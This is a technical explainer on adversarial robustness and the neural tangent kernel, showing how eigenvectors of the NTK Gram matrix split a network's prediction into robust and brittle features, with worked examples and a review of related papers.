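# Robust and non-robust features in the eigenvectors of the neural tangent kernel

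## What are robust features, and what is a neural tangent kernel?

A neural network can classify almost every photograph in a test set correctly and still fail when someone changes the pixels by an amount too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. One influential explanation is that these failures come from real patterns in the data that predict the label. Patterns that remain predictive after small changes to the input are called robust features, while those that predict the label only on unaltered images are called non-robust, or brittle, features. A deep network has no obvious list of its features, so it is hard to isolate one and determine which kind it is.

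The neural tangent kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are for the purpose of training a network. A very wide network trained in small steps behaves like kernel regression, a classical statistical method, with this function as its measure of similarity. In this special case, linear algebra splits the network's prediction into a sum of parts. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, used these parts as a list of features, tested each one for accuracy and robustness, and found both robust and non-robust features.

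### Adversarial examples

Take a classifier $f$ and an input $x$ that it labels correctly as $y$. An adversarial example is a nearby input $x+\delta$ that it gets wrong. "Nearby" needs a measure, and the usual one for images is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. Under an $\ell_\infty$ bound of $\epsilon$ the attacker may alter every pixel in the image, but none by more than $\epsilon$. The attacker looks for the allowed change that does the most damage:

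$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier gets more wrong. Training reduces it. The attacker increases it by changing only the input, while the network's weights stay fixed.

Attackers generally can't solve this maximization exactly, so they approximate it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in that direction. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023), a set of lecture notes from a course by Kempe, uses a linear classifier to give the original intuition for why this single step works so well. If the output is a weighted sum of the pixels, then moving each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction changes the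 output by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of pixels. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so imperceptible changes to each one can add up to a large change in the output.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the stronger method. It takes many smaller steps of the same kind, recomputes the gradient after each, and moves the image back inside the allowed bound whenever a step takes it outside. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Cagnetta and colleagues give typical settings of $\epsilon = 8/255$ (eight of the 255 brightness steps), a step size of $2/255$ and 40 steps. For MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, they give $\epsilon = 0.3$ on a scale from 0 to 1. Attacks with these settings completely break an ordinary network's predictions. Adversarial examples also transfer, meaning that an image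 made to fool one network often fools another with a different architecture.

The most successful defence so far is adversarial training, which trains the network on the worst version of each image that an attack can find within the bound. In practice, training alternates between attacking the current network and updating its weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. This raises robust accuracy, the share of correct answers on attacked images, but usually lowers clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on unchanged images. It also takes more computation than ordinary training because every update needs its own attack.

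### Fragile patterns that carry real information

Making a classifier robust can reduce its accuracy, as shown by a small artificial problem that Cagnetta and colleagues retell from earlier work by Dimitris Tsipras and others. The label is $+1$ or $-1$. One input coordinate equals the label 90% of the time. Each of $d$ further coordinates is mostly noise, with variance 1 and a mean of only $10/\sqrt{d}$ in the direction of the label. When $d$ is large, any one of these weak coordinates is nearly useless, but their average predicts the label more than 99% of the time. A classifier built for accuracy should therefore use the average. But an attacker who may shift each coordinate by $20/\sqrt{d}$ can reverse the means of all the weak ones at once, which makes their average predict the wrong label. With $d = 10{,}000$ that is a shift of 0.2, far below the noise in each weak coordinate and much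 too small to flip the strong one. A classifier that uses only the strong coordinate withstands this attack, but it is right only 90% of the time.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) claimed that ordinary image data contain signals that predict the label but that people cannot see. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use any predictive signal, they argued, and adversarial perturbations work by manipulating the ones people cannot see. This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since two networks trained on similar data are likely to pick up similar fragile signals. Much earlier work had treated adversarial examples as aberrations caused by high-dimensional geometry or by statistical flukes in the training set. Their evidence came mainly from two experiments in which they rebuilt the training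 set and left the training procedure unchanged.

In the wrong-label experiment, they chose a target class for each CIFAR-10 training image without looking at the picture. They ran PGD against a standard network until it assigned the image to the target class, then relabelled the image with that class. The perturbations were at most 0.5 in $\ell_2$ norm (the Euclidean length of the change, which is a different bound from $\ell_\infty$). This is small enough that the resulting training set looks mislabelled to a person, with a dog labelled "cat" or a ship labelled "frog". They trained a fresh network on this set and tested it on the original test images with their correct labels.

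When the targets were random, the new network scored 63.3%, against 95.3% for a network trained on the real data and 10% for guessing. However, the network might have learned from traces of the target's visible, robust pattern added by the perturbation. In a harsher version, every image of class 1 was therefore perturbed towards class 2 and labelled 2, and so on round the classes. The visible content then predicts the label perfectly on the training set, but a network that relies on it will give the wrong class for every clean test image. The network still scored 43.7% on the true test labels and only 16.2% on labels shifted by the same rule, which are the labels a network relying on visible content would predict. As a control, the same data was built with an adversarially trained network in place of the standard one, and the result reversed, with 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the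 shifted ones. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the random and fixed-rule versions of the experiment gave 87.9% and 64.4% respectively.

These numbers are hard to explain if adversarial perturbations are meaningless noise. Only the perturbations linked the images to their new labels in a useful way, and a network that learned from them could classify ordinary photographs.

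In the robustified-image experiment, the group instead tried to remove the fragile signals. They used the penultimate layer of an adversarially trained network, which gives the list of numbers from which the network makes its final decision. For each training image, they took a different, randomly chosen image and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until it produced nearly the same numbers in that layer as the original. They gave the new image the original's label. Whatever the robust network used should survive this procedure, and anything else in the image should be unrelated to the label. They then trained a new network on these images without attacks. The table gives accuracy on the real CIFAR-10 test set, with attacks bounded in $\ell_2$ norm.

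| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, bound 0.25 | Robust accuracy, bound 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robustified | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Control, built from a standard network | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

In the control row, the same procedure with a standard network as the source gives similar clean accuracy but practically no robustness, so the new network's robustness comes from the choice of which features to keep rather than from the procedure itself. Training on robustified data recovered well over half of the robustness of adversarial training at the smaller bound, but under a third at the larger one. Ilyas and colleagues attributed the shortfall partly to imperfect generalization and partly to the difference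 between the robustified images and real ones.

The experiments support the view that adversarial vulnerability arises from useful but fragile features. They leave open whether it also has other causes, a question that *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) addresses.

### What counts as useful, robust or brittle

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature, for two-class problems with labels $+1$ and $-1$, as any function that turns an input into a number. They shift and scale each feature to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if its output correlates with the label, meaning that the average of $y\,f(x)$ is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. A useful feature whose worst-case average falls below zero is non-robust.

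Tsilivis and Kempe kept the structure and replaced correlation by accuracy. They treat a feature $\phi$ as a classifier in its own right, which answers with the sign of its output, and record two numbers:

$$\rho = \Pr\big[\operatorname{sign}\phi(x) = y\big], \qquad \gamma = \Pr\big[\operatorname{sign}\phi(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every allowed } \delta\big]$$

The feature is useful if $\rho$ beats the score from always guessing the most common label. A useful feature is robust if $\gamma$ is clearly above zero, so that no attacker can reduce its accuracy to zero. It is brittle if $\gamma$ is zero or nearly zero. (The paper's term for brittle is "useful, non-robust".) The stated reason for using accuracy instead of correlation with a label of $\pm 1$ is convenience, since only accuracy extends directly to problems with many classes, where a feature outputs one score per class and predicts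 the class with the highest score.

The change also affects how much each input counts. Correlation depends on the size of the output as well as its sign, so a few inputs with very large outputs can dominate the average, whereas accuracy counts each input once. The two definitions also set different thresholds for robustness. Consider a feature that only outputs $+1$ or $-1$. Its correlation with the label is twice its accuracy minus one, so a correlation of zero corresponds to an accuracy of 50%. If an attack cuts its accuracy to 20%, its worst-case correlation is $-0.6$, and the feature is non-robust by the 2019 definition. It is robust by the 2022 definition, because 20% is well above zero. In the work on kernels, "robust" is therefore a fairly weak requirement, which a feature can meet even if its accuracy under attack is below 50%, and "brittle" is a correspondingly strict one.

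Both definitions apply to any function of the input. In their experiments, Ilyas and colleagues used penultimate-layer activations, the common choice. The kernel provides a different set of functions.

### The neural tangent kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the object. Write $f(x;w)$ for the output of a network with weights $w$ on input $x$. The gradient $\nabla_w f(x;w)$ is a long list, one entry per weight, of how much the output at $x$ would move if that weight moved slightly. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the inner product of two such lists:

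$$\Theta(x,x') = \nabla_w f(x;w)^{\top}\, \nabla_w f(x';w)$$

If the kernel's value is large and positive, the same weights affect the outputs at both inputs in the same direction, so a training step that raises the output at $x'$ also raises it at $x$. If the value is zero, a small training step on one input does not change the output at the other.

This follows from the chain rule. Suppose training lowers the squared error on $n$ training pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ by gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, in steps so small that time is effectively continuous. The weights move along the gradient of the error, the output at any input $x$ moves with the weights, and combining the two gives

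$$\frac{d f_t(x)}{dt} = -\eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Theta_t(x,x_i)\,\big(f_t(x_i)-y_i\big)$$

Each training example contributes its current error, weighted by its similarity to $x$. The equation holds for differentiable networks of any width, but it is not much use by itself because $\Theta_t$ depends on the weights, which change during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers, the kernel stays constant throughout training. It also no longer depends on the random draw of the initial weights, only on their variance, the network's depth and its activation function. With a constant kernel, the equation is linear and has an explicit solution.

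To write that solution down, collect the kernel values for every pair of training inputs in an $n \times n$ table, the Gram matrix $\Theta(X,X)$, where $X$ stands for the whole set of training inputs and $Y$ for the list of their labels. The Gram matrix is symmetric, so it has $n$ mutually perpendicular eigenvectors $v_1,\dots,v_n$: directions that the matrix only stretches, by factors $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$, the eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to each training image, and it helps to think of it as a pattern of labels that one could try to fit. Starting from a network whose output is zero everywhere, the prediction at time $t$ is

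$$f_t(x) = \Theta(x,X)^{\top}\, \Theta(X,X)^{-1}\, \big(I - e^{-\eta\,\Theta(X,X)\,t}\big)\, Y$$

and as $t$ goes to infinity the bracket tends to the identity matrix $I$, which leaves

$$f_\infty(x) = \Theta(x,X)^{\top}\, \Theta(X,X)^{-1}\, Y$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. $Y$ holds the training labels. The bracket gives the share of them that the network has fitted by time $t$. Along eigenvector $v_i$ this share is $1 - e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, which rises from zero toward one, faster for larger $\lambda_i$. The inverse Gram matrix corrects for overlap among the training inputs, so that ten near-copies of one image do not count ten times. $\Theta(x,X)$ lists the similarity of the new input to each training input. The prediction is thus a weighted sum of these similarities, and its sign gives the class.

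For example, suppose two training inputs each have kernel value 2 with themselves and 1 with each other. The eigenvectors are the "same" pattern, proportional to $(1,1)$, with eigenvalue 3, and the "opposite" pattern, proportional to $(1,-1)$, with eigenvalue 1. If the labels are $+1$ and $-1$, the final prediction for a new input with similarities $a$ and $b$ to the two training inputs is $a-b$, so it gets the label of whichever one it resembles more. If both labels are $+1$, the prediction is $(a+b)/3$, where dividing by 3 corrects for the overlap between the training inputs. Training is also faster when both labels are $+1$, with an error that shrinks as $e^{-3\eta t}$ instead of $e^{-\eta t}$, because a step on either input also reduces the error on the other.

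On real data the spread of speeds can be much wider. Jacot and colleagues used a network 10,000 units wide to compute the three largest eigenvalues for 512 MNIST digits, which were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first pattern is almost constant across the images. A network in this limit needs about 42 times as long to fit the second pattern as to fit the first to the same precision. They argued that this supports stopping training early, because the slow directions tend to be the noisy ones.

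A real network starts with random weights, so its initial output is a random function rather than zero, and part of that function remains in its predictions on new inputs after training. The formula gives the average prediction over these random starts. Tsilivis and Kempe often subtract the initial output before comparing a trained network with the kernel. One can also build the network as the difference of two identical copies, so that its output starts at exactly zero.

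The Gram matrix is a sum over its eigenvectors, so the prediction is too. Tsilivis and Kempe call each eigenvector's contribution to the prediction a feature.

### When a network behaves like its kernel

The closed formula needs a wide network, a suitable initialization and a small learning rate. The initialization draws the weights from a standard normal distribution and divides each layer's input by the square root of its width. This scaling lets the weights stay near their starting values, because when there are many weights, each has to move only a little to produce the needed change in the output. For a network with one hidden layer of width $m$, Cagnetta and colleagues bound the total movement of the weights and the change in the Gram matrix by quantities that shrink like $1/\sqrt{m}$, provided the learning rate is below $2/(\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max})$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ and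 $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. Jacot and colleagues trained networks of width 500 and 10,000 for 200 steps, and found that the kernel of the narrower network grew noticeably while that of the wider one hardly changed.

The formula also assumes squared error, whereas most classifiers train on cross-entropy, which keeps falling as confidence in the correct class grows. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, proved that if a fully connected or residual network of any finite width trains on cross-entropy forever, its kernel moves away from its limit. The outputs must keep growing to reduce the loss, so the weights cannot stay near their starting point. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, showed that the kernel stays nearly constant if training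 either penalizes moving away from the initial weights or uses smoothed labels, which give every class some positive probability. Even then the exponential formula does not apply, because the training equation is no longer linear in the outputs. Studies that rely on the formula, including the one by Tsilivis and Kempe, treat classification as regression on the labels and predict the class from the sign of the output or the highest score.

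Training in which the kernel barely changes is called the kernel regime, or lazy training. In the feature-learning regime the kernel changes substantially, and most practical networks, with their moderate widths and large learning rates, train in this regime. One can still compute a kernel from such a network's actual weights at any point in training, but this kernel, the empirical NTK, describes the network only at that point. According to Cagnetta and colleagues, measurements on standard architectures are broadly consistent in showing that the empirical NTK changes quickly at the start of training and then, long before the loss converges, changes only in scale.

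The two-way split may be too simple. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, found that as the network gets wider, the movement of each hidden neuron vanishes but the combined movement of the layer does not. They argue that it is misleading to say that nothing in the representation changes under lazy training. They accept the closed-form prediction and use it themselves.

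The training regime determines which robust and brittle features there are to examine. In the kernel regime, the architecture and the training inputs fix the Gram matrix and its eigenvectors before training starts; the labels enter only through $Y$. Training therefore adds no candidate features and only fits the existing ones at different speeds. In the feature-learning regime, the eigenvectors change during training, so a feature found in the initial kernel may have no counterpart in the final one.

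## How does the kernel split a prediction into features?

The features that Tsilivis and Kempe studied come from expanding the Gram matrix $\Theta(X,X)$ in its eigenvectors in the converged prediction $f_\infty(x) = \Theta(x,X)^{\top}\Theta(X,X)^{-1}Y$. This algebra alone restricts what such a feature can be, without any measurements on images.

### The formula

The Gram matrix equals the sum of $\lambda_i v_i v_i^{\top}$ over its unit-length eigenvectors. Each $v_i v_i^{\top}$ is a projection: applied to the list of labels, it returns the part of that list that lies along $v_i$. Inverting the matrix inverts the eigenvalues and leaves the eigenvectors alone:

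$$\Theta(X,X)^{-1} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\lambda_i}\, v_i v_i^{\top}$$

Substituting this into the prediction gives

$$f_\infty(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x), \qquad f_i(x) = \frac{1}{\lambda_i}\,\Theta(x,X)^{\top} v_i\, v_i^{\top} Y$$

and $f_i$ is the $i$-th NTK feature. From right to left, $v_i^{\top}Y$ is a single number that measures how well the labels line up with the pattern $v_i$. Multiplying it by $v_i$ gives every training input a weight. The row $\Theta(x,X)^{\top}$ adds up the similarities of the new input to the training inputs with those weights, and $1/\lambda_i$ rescales the result. The features sum to the full prediction at every input, not only at the training inputs.

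The inverse exists only if every eigenvalue is positive, which Cagnetta and colleagues assume. If some are zero, the pseudo-inverse replaces it, inverting the nonzero eigenvalues and dropping the rest. Gradient descent starting from zero output reaches the same function, because it never moves the outputs along an eigenvector whose eigenvalue is zero. Before convergence, the prediction is the same sum with feature $i$ multiplied by $1-e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, the share of that feature fitted by time $t$.

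On the training inputs the formula simplifies. There, $\Theta(x,X)$ becomes the Gram matrix itself, and $\Theta(X,X)v_i = \lambda_i v_i$, so

$$f_i(X) = \frac{1}{\lambda_i}\,\lambda_i\, v_i v_i^{\top} Y = v_i v_i^{\top} Y$$

On the training inputs, the eigenvalue cancels at convergence, so a feature's size depends only on how well its eigenvector matches the labels. With labels of $\pm1$, the squares $(v_i^{\top}Y)^2$ add up to $n$, so $(v_i^{\top}Y)^2/n$ is the share of the labels that feature $i$ accounts for, and a feature with a tiny eigenvalue can account for a large share. Tsilivis and Kempe's remark that each eigenvalue weights the importance of its feature in the final prediction is a fair description of a network stopped early, but it doesn't hold on the training inputs at convergence.

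The same expression shows that the average of $y\,f_i(x)$ over the training inputs is $(v_i^{\top}Y)^2/n$, which is never negative. So no NTK feature favours the wrong labels on average over the training data. A feature can still misclassify half or more of the training inputs, because a few large correct outputs can outweigh many small wrong ones. The result also guarantees nothing about new inputs, so a feature's usefulness has to be measured on held-out data.

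Replacing $v_i$ by $-v_i$ does not change the features, because the eigenvector appears twice and the signs cancel. Multiplying the whole kernel by a constant changes the speed of training but not the features, because the constant appears in both $\Theta(x,X)$ and $\lambda_i$ and cancels. So if the empirical NTK of a practical network changes only in scale late in training, the features computed from it do not change.

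The formula also covers problems with $k$ classes, where $Y$ has one column per class and $v_i^{\top}Y$ is a list of $k$ class scores. These scores are the same for every input, and the feature multiplies them by a single function of $x$. It predicts the class with the largest score where that function is positive and the class with the smallest score where it is negative. A single NTK feature can therefore predict only two of the classes. On ten equally common digits, its accuracy cannot exceed 20%, and a "useful" feature is one with accuracy between 10% and 20%.

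### Four points worked by hand

The simplest network is a single linear layer, $f(x;w) = w^{\top}x$. Its gradient with respect to the weights is the input itself, so its NTK is the linear kernel $\Theta(x,x') = x^{\top}x'$. Deeper linear networks have the same kernel in the infinite-width limit, up to a constant factor, according to *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026).

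Take four training points with two coordinates each. The points $(3,-0.1)$ and $(1,0.1)$ have label $+1$. The point $(-1,-0.1)$ has label $-1$ and appears twice. The inner products give the Gram matrix

$$\Theta(X,X) = \begin{pmatrix} 9.01 & 2.99 & -2.99 & -2.99\\ 2.99 & 1.01 & -1.01 & -1.01\\ -2.99 & -1.01 & 1.01 & 1.01\\ -2.99 & -1.01 & 1.01 & 1.01\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the kernel matrix by $(3,1,-1,-1)$ gives 12 times that vector, and multiplying it by $(-1,1,-1,-1)$ gives 0.04 times that vector, so these are eigenvectors with eigenvalues 12 and 0.04. The other two eigenvalues are zero because the points have only two coordinates. The matrix therefore has no inverse, and this case needs the pseudo-inverse.

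At unit length the eigenvectors are $v_1 = (3,1,-1,-1)/\sqrt{12}$ and $v_2 = (-1,1,-1,-1)/2$. With $Y = (1,1,-1,-1)$, the label matches are $v_1^{\top}Y = 6/\sqrt{12} = \sqrt3$ and $v_2^{\top}Y = 1$. For a new input $x = (x_1,x_2)$, the weighted similarities $\Theta(x,X)^{\top}v_i$ come to $\sqrt{12}\,x_1$ and $0.2\,x_2$. Putting the pieces together,

$$f_1(x) = \frac{1}{12}\cdot\sqrt{12}\,x_1\cdot\sqrt3 = 0.5\,x_1, \qquad f_2(x) = \frac{1}{0.04}\cdot 0.2\,x_2\cdot 1 = 5\,x_2$$

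An attacker can now change each coordinate by up to 0.2. The worst change moves $f_1$ by 0.1, $f_2$ by 1.0 and their sum by 1.1, always towards the wrong label. The table gives each output before and after the attack.

| Point | Label | $f_1 = 0.5x_1$ | $f_2 = 5x_2$ | Full prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $(3,-0.1)$ | $+1$ | 1.5 → 1.4 | −0.5 → −1.5 | 1.0 → −0.1 |
| $(1,0.1)$ | $+1$ | 0.5 → 0.4 | 0.5 → −0.5 | 1.0 → −0.1 |
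| $(-1,-0.1)$, twice | $-1$ | −0.5 → −0.4 | −0.5 → 0.5 | −1.0 → 0.1 |
| Correct | | 4 of 4 → 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 → 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 → 0 of 4 |

Both features are useful here because they do better than always guessing one label, which would get 2 of the 4 points right. The first feature is robust and the second is brittle. The full prediction fits the labels exactly but misclassifies every point under attack, although part of it alone would classify all four correctly under the same attack.

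The regression uses $f_2$ because squared error is zero only when the outputs are exactly $+1$ and $-1$. The first feature, $f_1$, already gets every sign right, but its outputs are 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Adding $f_2$ corrects them, for example by lowering the output at $(3,-0.1)$ from 1.5 to 1. In the sense above, $f_2$ accounts for a quarter of the labels and $f_1$ for three quarters, though the eigenvalue of $f_2$ is 300 times smaller.

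Training also fits the second feature 300 times more slowly than the first. The classifier labels all four points correctly from the first step, but the attack does not succeed on any of them until training has fitted about 80% of the second feature, long after the first has converged. Further training moves the outputs closer to $\pm1$ and makes the classifier easier to fool.

### Splitting the gradient of the loss

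An attack such as FGSM starts from the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. In the two-class case this gradient splits along the same lines as the prediction. Tsilivis and Kempe convert the output into a probability for the label $+1$ with the sigmoid function, $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, and use cross-entropy, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label. Differentiating gives

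$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x),y) = -y\,\sigma(-y f(x))\,\nabla_x f(x)$$

where $\sigma(-yf(x))$ is the probability assigned to the wrong label. The formula holds for the full prediction and equally for a single feature used as a classifier. Since $\nabla_x f_\infty$ is the sum of the $\nabla_x f_i$, one can replace each $\nabla_x f_i$ by the feature's own loss gradient divided by its own factor. The result is

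$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\infty(x),y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_i(x),y), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\sigma(-y f_\infty(x))}{\sigma(-y f_i(x))}$$

Each weight $\alpha_i$ is the probability of the wrong label under the full prediction divided by its probability under the corresponding feature. Both probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the weight is always positive.

At the point $(3,-0.1)$ from the example, the outputs are 1 for the full prediction, 1.5 for the first feature and −0.5 for the second. The wrong-label probabilities are 0.269, 0.182 and 0.622, so $\alpha_1 = 1.47$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.43$. The loss gradients for the two features are $(-0.09, 0)$ and $(0,-3.11)$. Their sum, weighted by $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, is $(-0.13,-1.34)$, the gradient of the full loss.

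The weights $\alpha_i$ do not measure the importance of the features. The second feature has the smaller weight here but supplies the part of the gradient that is ten times larger. The denominator of each $\alpha_i$ cancels with the same factor in that feature's loss gradient, leaving $\nabla_x f_i$ times a factor common to all features. This makes $\nabla_x f_i$ the useful quantity. It has one entry per pixel, so it can be displayed as an image, and Tsilivis and Kempe used it to show what individual features respond to.

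The gradient splits into features, but the FGSM perturbation does not. FGSM keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, and the signs of the features' gradients do not generally add up to the sign of their sum. A feature with a small gradient may have no effect on the perturbation if another feature outweighs it at every pixel. With more than two classes, the prediction's gradient still splits into features, but the weight that relates each part to the feature's own loss can be negative.

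### Goh's linear features

Useful, non-robust features of a linear model had appeared in the literature three years earlier. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, a published comment on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues, asked what such features look like and studied the linear case, where everything is explicit. His features have the form $f(x) = a^{\top}x/\|a\|_\Sigma$, where $\|a\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{a^{\top}\mathbb{E}[xx^{\top}]\,a}$ scales the output to variance one on data with mean zero. The correlation with the label under attack is then

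$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}[y f(x)] - \epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The first term is the feature's usefulness and the second is its non-robustness. The norm $\|a\|_*$ is the largest change in $a^{\top}x$ that a perturbation of size one can cause. For an $\ell_\infty$ bound, it is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in $a$, and for an $\ell_2$ bound, it is the Euclidean length of $a$.

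The formula with $\epsilon = 0.2$ lowers the value for the four points from 0.87 to 0.75 for the first feature, from 0.50 to −1.50 for the second, and from 1.00 to −0.10 for the full prediction. The subtraction is valid even though the points don't have mean zero. Correlation and accuracy lead to the same conclusions in this case.

For real data, Goh used the trucks and frogs in CIFAR-10, and as his features the singular vectors of the data, which are the eigenvectors of $X^{\top}X$ in pixel space. They are NTK features in disguise. With the linear kernel, if $u_i$ is the unit-length singular vector that belongs to $\lambda_i$, the formula for an NTK feature reduces to

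$$f_i(x) = \frac{v_i^{\top}Y}{\sqrt{\lambda_i}}\; u_i^{\top}x$$

which differs from Goh's feature only by a constant. Under an $\ell_2$ attack he found that the high-frequency directions were both less useful and less robust. Features that were useful and non-robust seemed to be missing from the plot. This is a fact about those images and that measure rather than about linear kernels in general, since $5x_2$ above is an individual singular direction that is useful and brittle.

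Goh then built the missing kind, useful but non-robust features, by combining directions in two ways. The first adds up all the directions below some threshold of robustness, each with the sign of its correlation with the label. This combines many weak, fragile signals into one strong, fragile signal, as in the toy problem of Tsipras and others. The second mixes a robust, useful direction with a non-robust, useless one. The mixture is predictive because of the first direction and fragile because of the second, so it meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature even though the fragile direction carries no information. Goh regarded this as a flaw in the definition.

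In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues agreed that their definitions allow such mixtures, but argued that their experiments rule them out as the explanation. In the wrong-label experiment with the fixed rule, an attack on a mixture would flip only its useless part. The robust part would still be paired with the wrong label, so a network trained on those images would fail on the real test set, but their network scored well above chance.

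Goh's point applies to any function tested as a whole. In the four-point example, the full prediction counts as brittle even though part of it withstands the attack completely. We therefore learn little about a function's parts from knowing that it is brittle, which is a reason to want a principled way to separate them. The eigenvectors provide one, though a feature from a single eigenvector may still be a mixture in Goh's sense.

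### Other things called features

The more common features are penultimate-layer activations, which come from the trained weights, with one feature per neuron in that layer. NTK features come from the gradients with respect to the weights in every layer, with one feature per training input.

If only the last layer trains, the gradient is the vector of penultimate activations, $\phi(x)$, and the kernel is $\phi(x)^{\top}\phi(x')$, so the kernel's features come directly from the activations. *Robust Feature Inference* (Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2023) defines features as projections of $\phi(x)$ onto the eigenvectors of the matrix of average products of activations. The last-layer kernel gives the same directions, but in the paper the weights on them come from the trained network rather than from kernel regression. The full NTK can pick out different information. In *Feature Identification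 via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) compared the leading eigenvectors of the empirical NTK with the principal components of the activations in Gemma-3-270M, a small language model from Google. On a set of short children's stories, the kernel's eigenvectors matched grammatical properties, such as parts of speech, better than the same number of principal components did.

Principal components of the inputs are directions in pixel space along which the centred data vary most. With a linear kernel and centred data, they give the same directions as the NTK features. With uncentred data the directions shift a little; in the four-point example, centring would tilt the axes by about half a degree. With a nonlinear kernel the correspondence ends. For a two-layer network with ReLU activations (which set negative values to zero) and a frozen output layer, Tsilivis and Kempe use the kernel

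$$\Theta(x,x') = \left(\frac12 - \frac{\theta}{2\pi}\right)x^{\top}x'$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two inputs. The factor in front makes the features nonlinear functions of the pixels, and there can be many more of them. With 10,000 colour images of 3,072 values each, a linear kernel has at most 3,072 nonzero eigenvalues, while a nonlinear one can have 10,000.

A further relative is the Mercer eigenfunction, which belongs to the whole distribution of inputs rather than to a training set. Lim and colleagues define it as a function $\phi_i$ that satisfies

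$$\lambda\,\phi_i(x) = \int \Theta(x,s)\,\phi_i(s)\,d\rho(s)$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of inputs and $\phi_i$ has mean square one. It depends on neither the labels nor the particular sample. The Gram matrix gives an estimate of it: for the leading eigenvalues and a large training set, the NTK feature $f_i(x)$ is close to $\phi_i(x)$ times the average of $y\,\phi_i(x)$. Far down the spectrum the estimate becomes poor, and the NTK features there depend heavily on which inputs happened to be in the training set.

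In the population view, large eigenvalues do not always mean large influence. Lim and colleagues studied a linear network on clustered data and found that directions towards bigger clusters have larger eigenvalues and also get more weight after training. But when the data within each cluster has very little spread, cluster size no longer affects the trained weights, though it still affects the eigenvalues.

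### When eigenvalues nearly coincide

If two eigenvalues are equal, their eigenvectors are not unique. Any two perpendicular directions in the plane they span can serve as the eigenvectors, and different pairs give different features. Suppose a linear kernel has two training points, $(1,0)$ with label $+1$ and $(0,1)$ with label $-1$. The Gram matrix is the identity, so both eigenvalues are 1. The eigenvectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ give the features $x_1$ and $-x_2$, each of which gets one training point right and outputs zero on the other. The eigenvectors $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ instead give one feature, $x_1-x_2$, that gets both points right, and another that is zero everywhere. The features sum to $x_1-x_2$ in both cases. Only this total contribution of the tied eigenvectors is well defined, while the number of useful features, and how useful each one is, can depend on an arbitrary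 choice of eigenvectors.

Exact ties between eigenvalues are common in idealized models. In the cluster model of Lim and colleagues, where each cluster spreads equally in all directions, every direction perpendicular to all the cluster centres has the same eigenvalue. With ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, at least 3,062 independent directions share that eigenvalue.

Exact ties are unlikely on real images, but near-ties cause almost the same trouble, because a small change to the Gram matrix can rotate the eigenvectors a long way. For example, if two eigenvalues are 1.001 and 1, adding an off-diagonal entry of 0.001 between their eigenvectors rotates them by about 32 degrees. Leaving out a few training images could easily have an effect of that size where thousands of eigenvalues crowd together. A leading feature with a clear gap around its eigenvalue is stable enough to examine and name.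 The label "robust" or "brittle" means much less for a single feature deep in the spectrum, although a statement about a whole band of neighbouring features can still hold.

Lin handled the problem by comparing whole blocks of eigenvectors instead of single ones. In a small network trained to add numbers modulo 29, the empirical NTK's eigenvalues fell into two blocks of 56, with a sharp drop after each. The network is known to use periodic functions, and Lin measured how much of each 28-dimensional family of these functions lay inside the span of a block, with 28 as a perfect score. The first block scored 27.54 for the functions of one of the two input numbers, and the second scored 26.53 for the functions of their sum, compared with about 1.8 for random directions.

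## Which of these features are robust and which are brittle?

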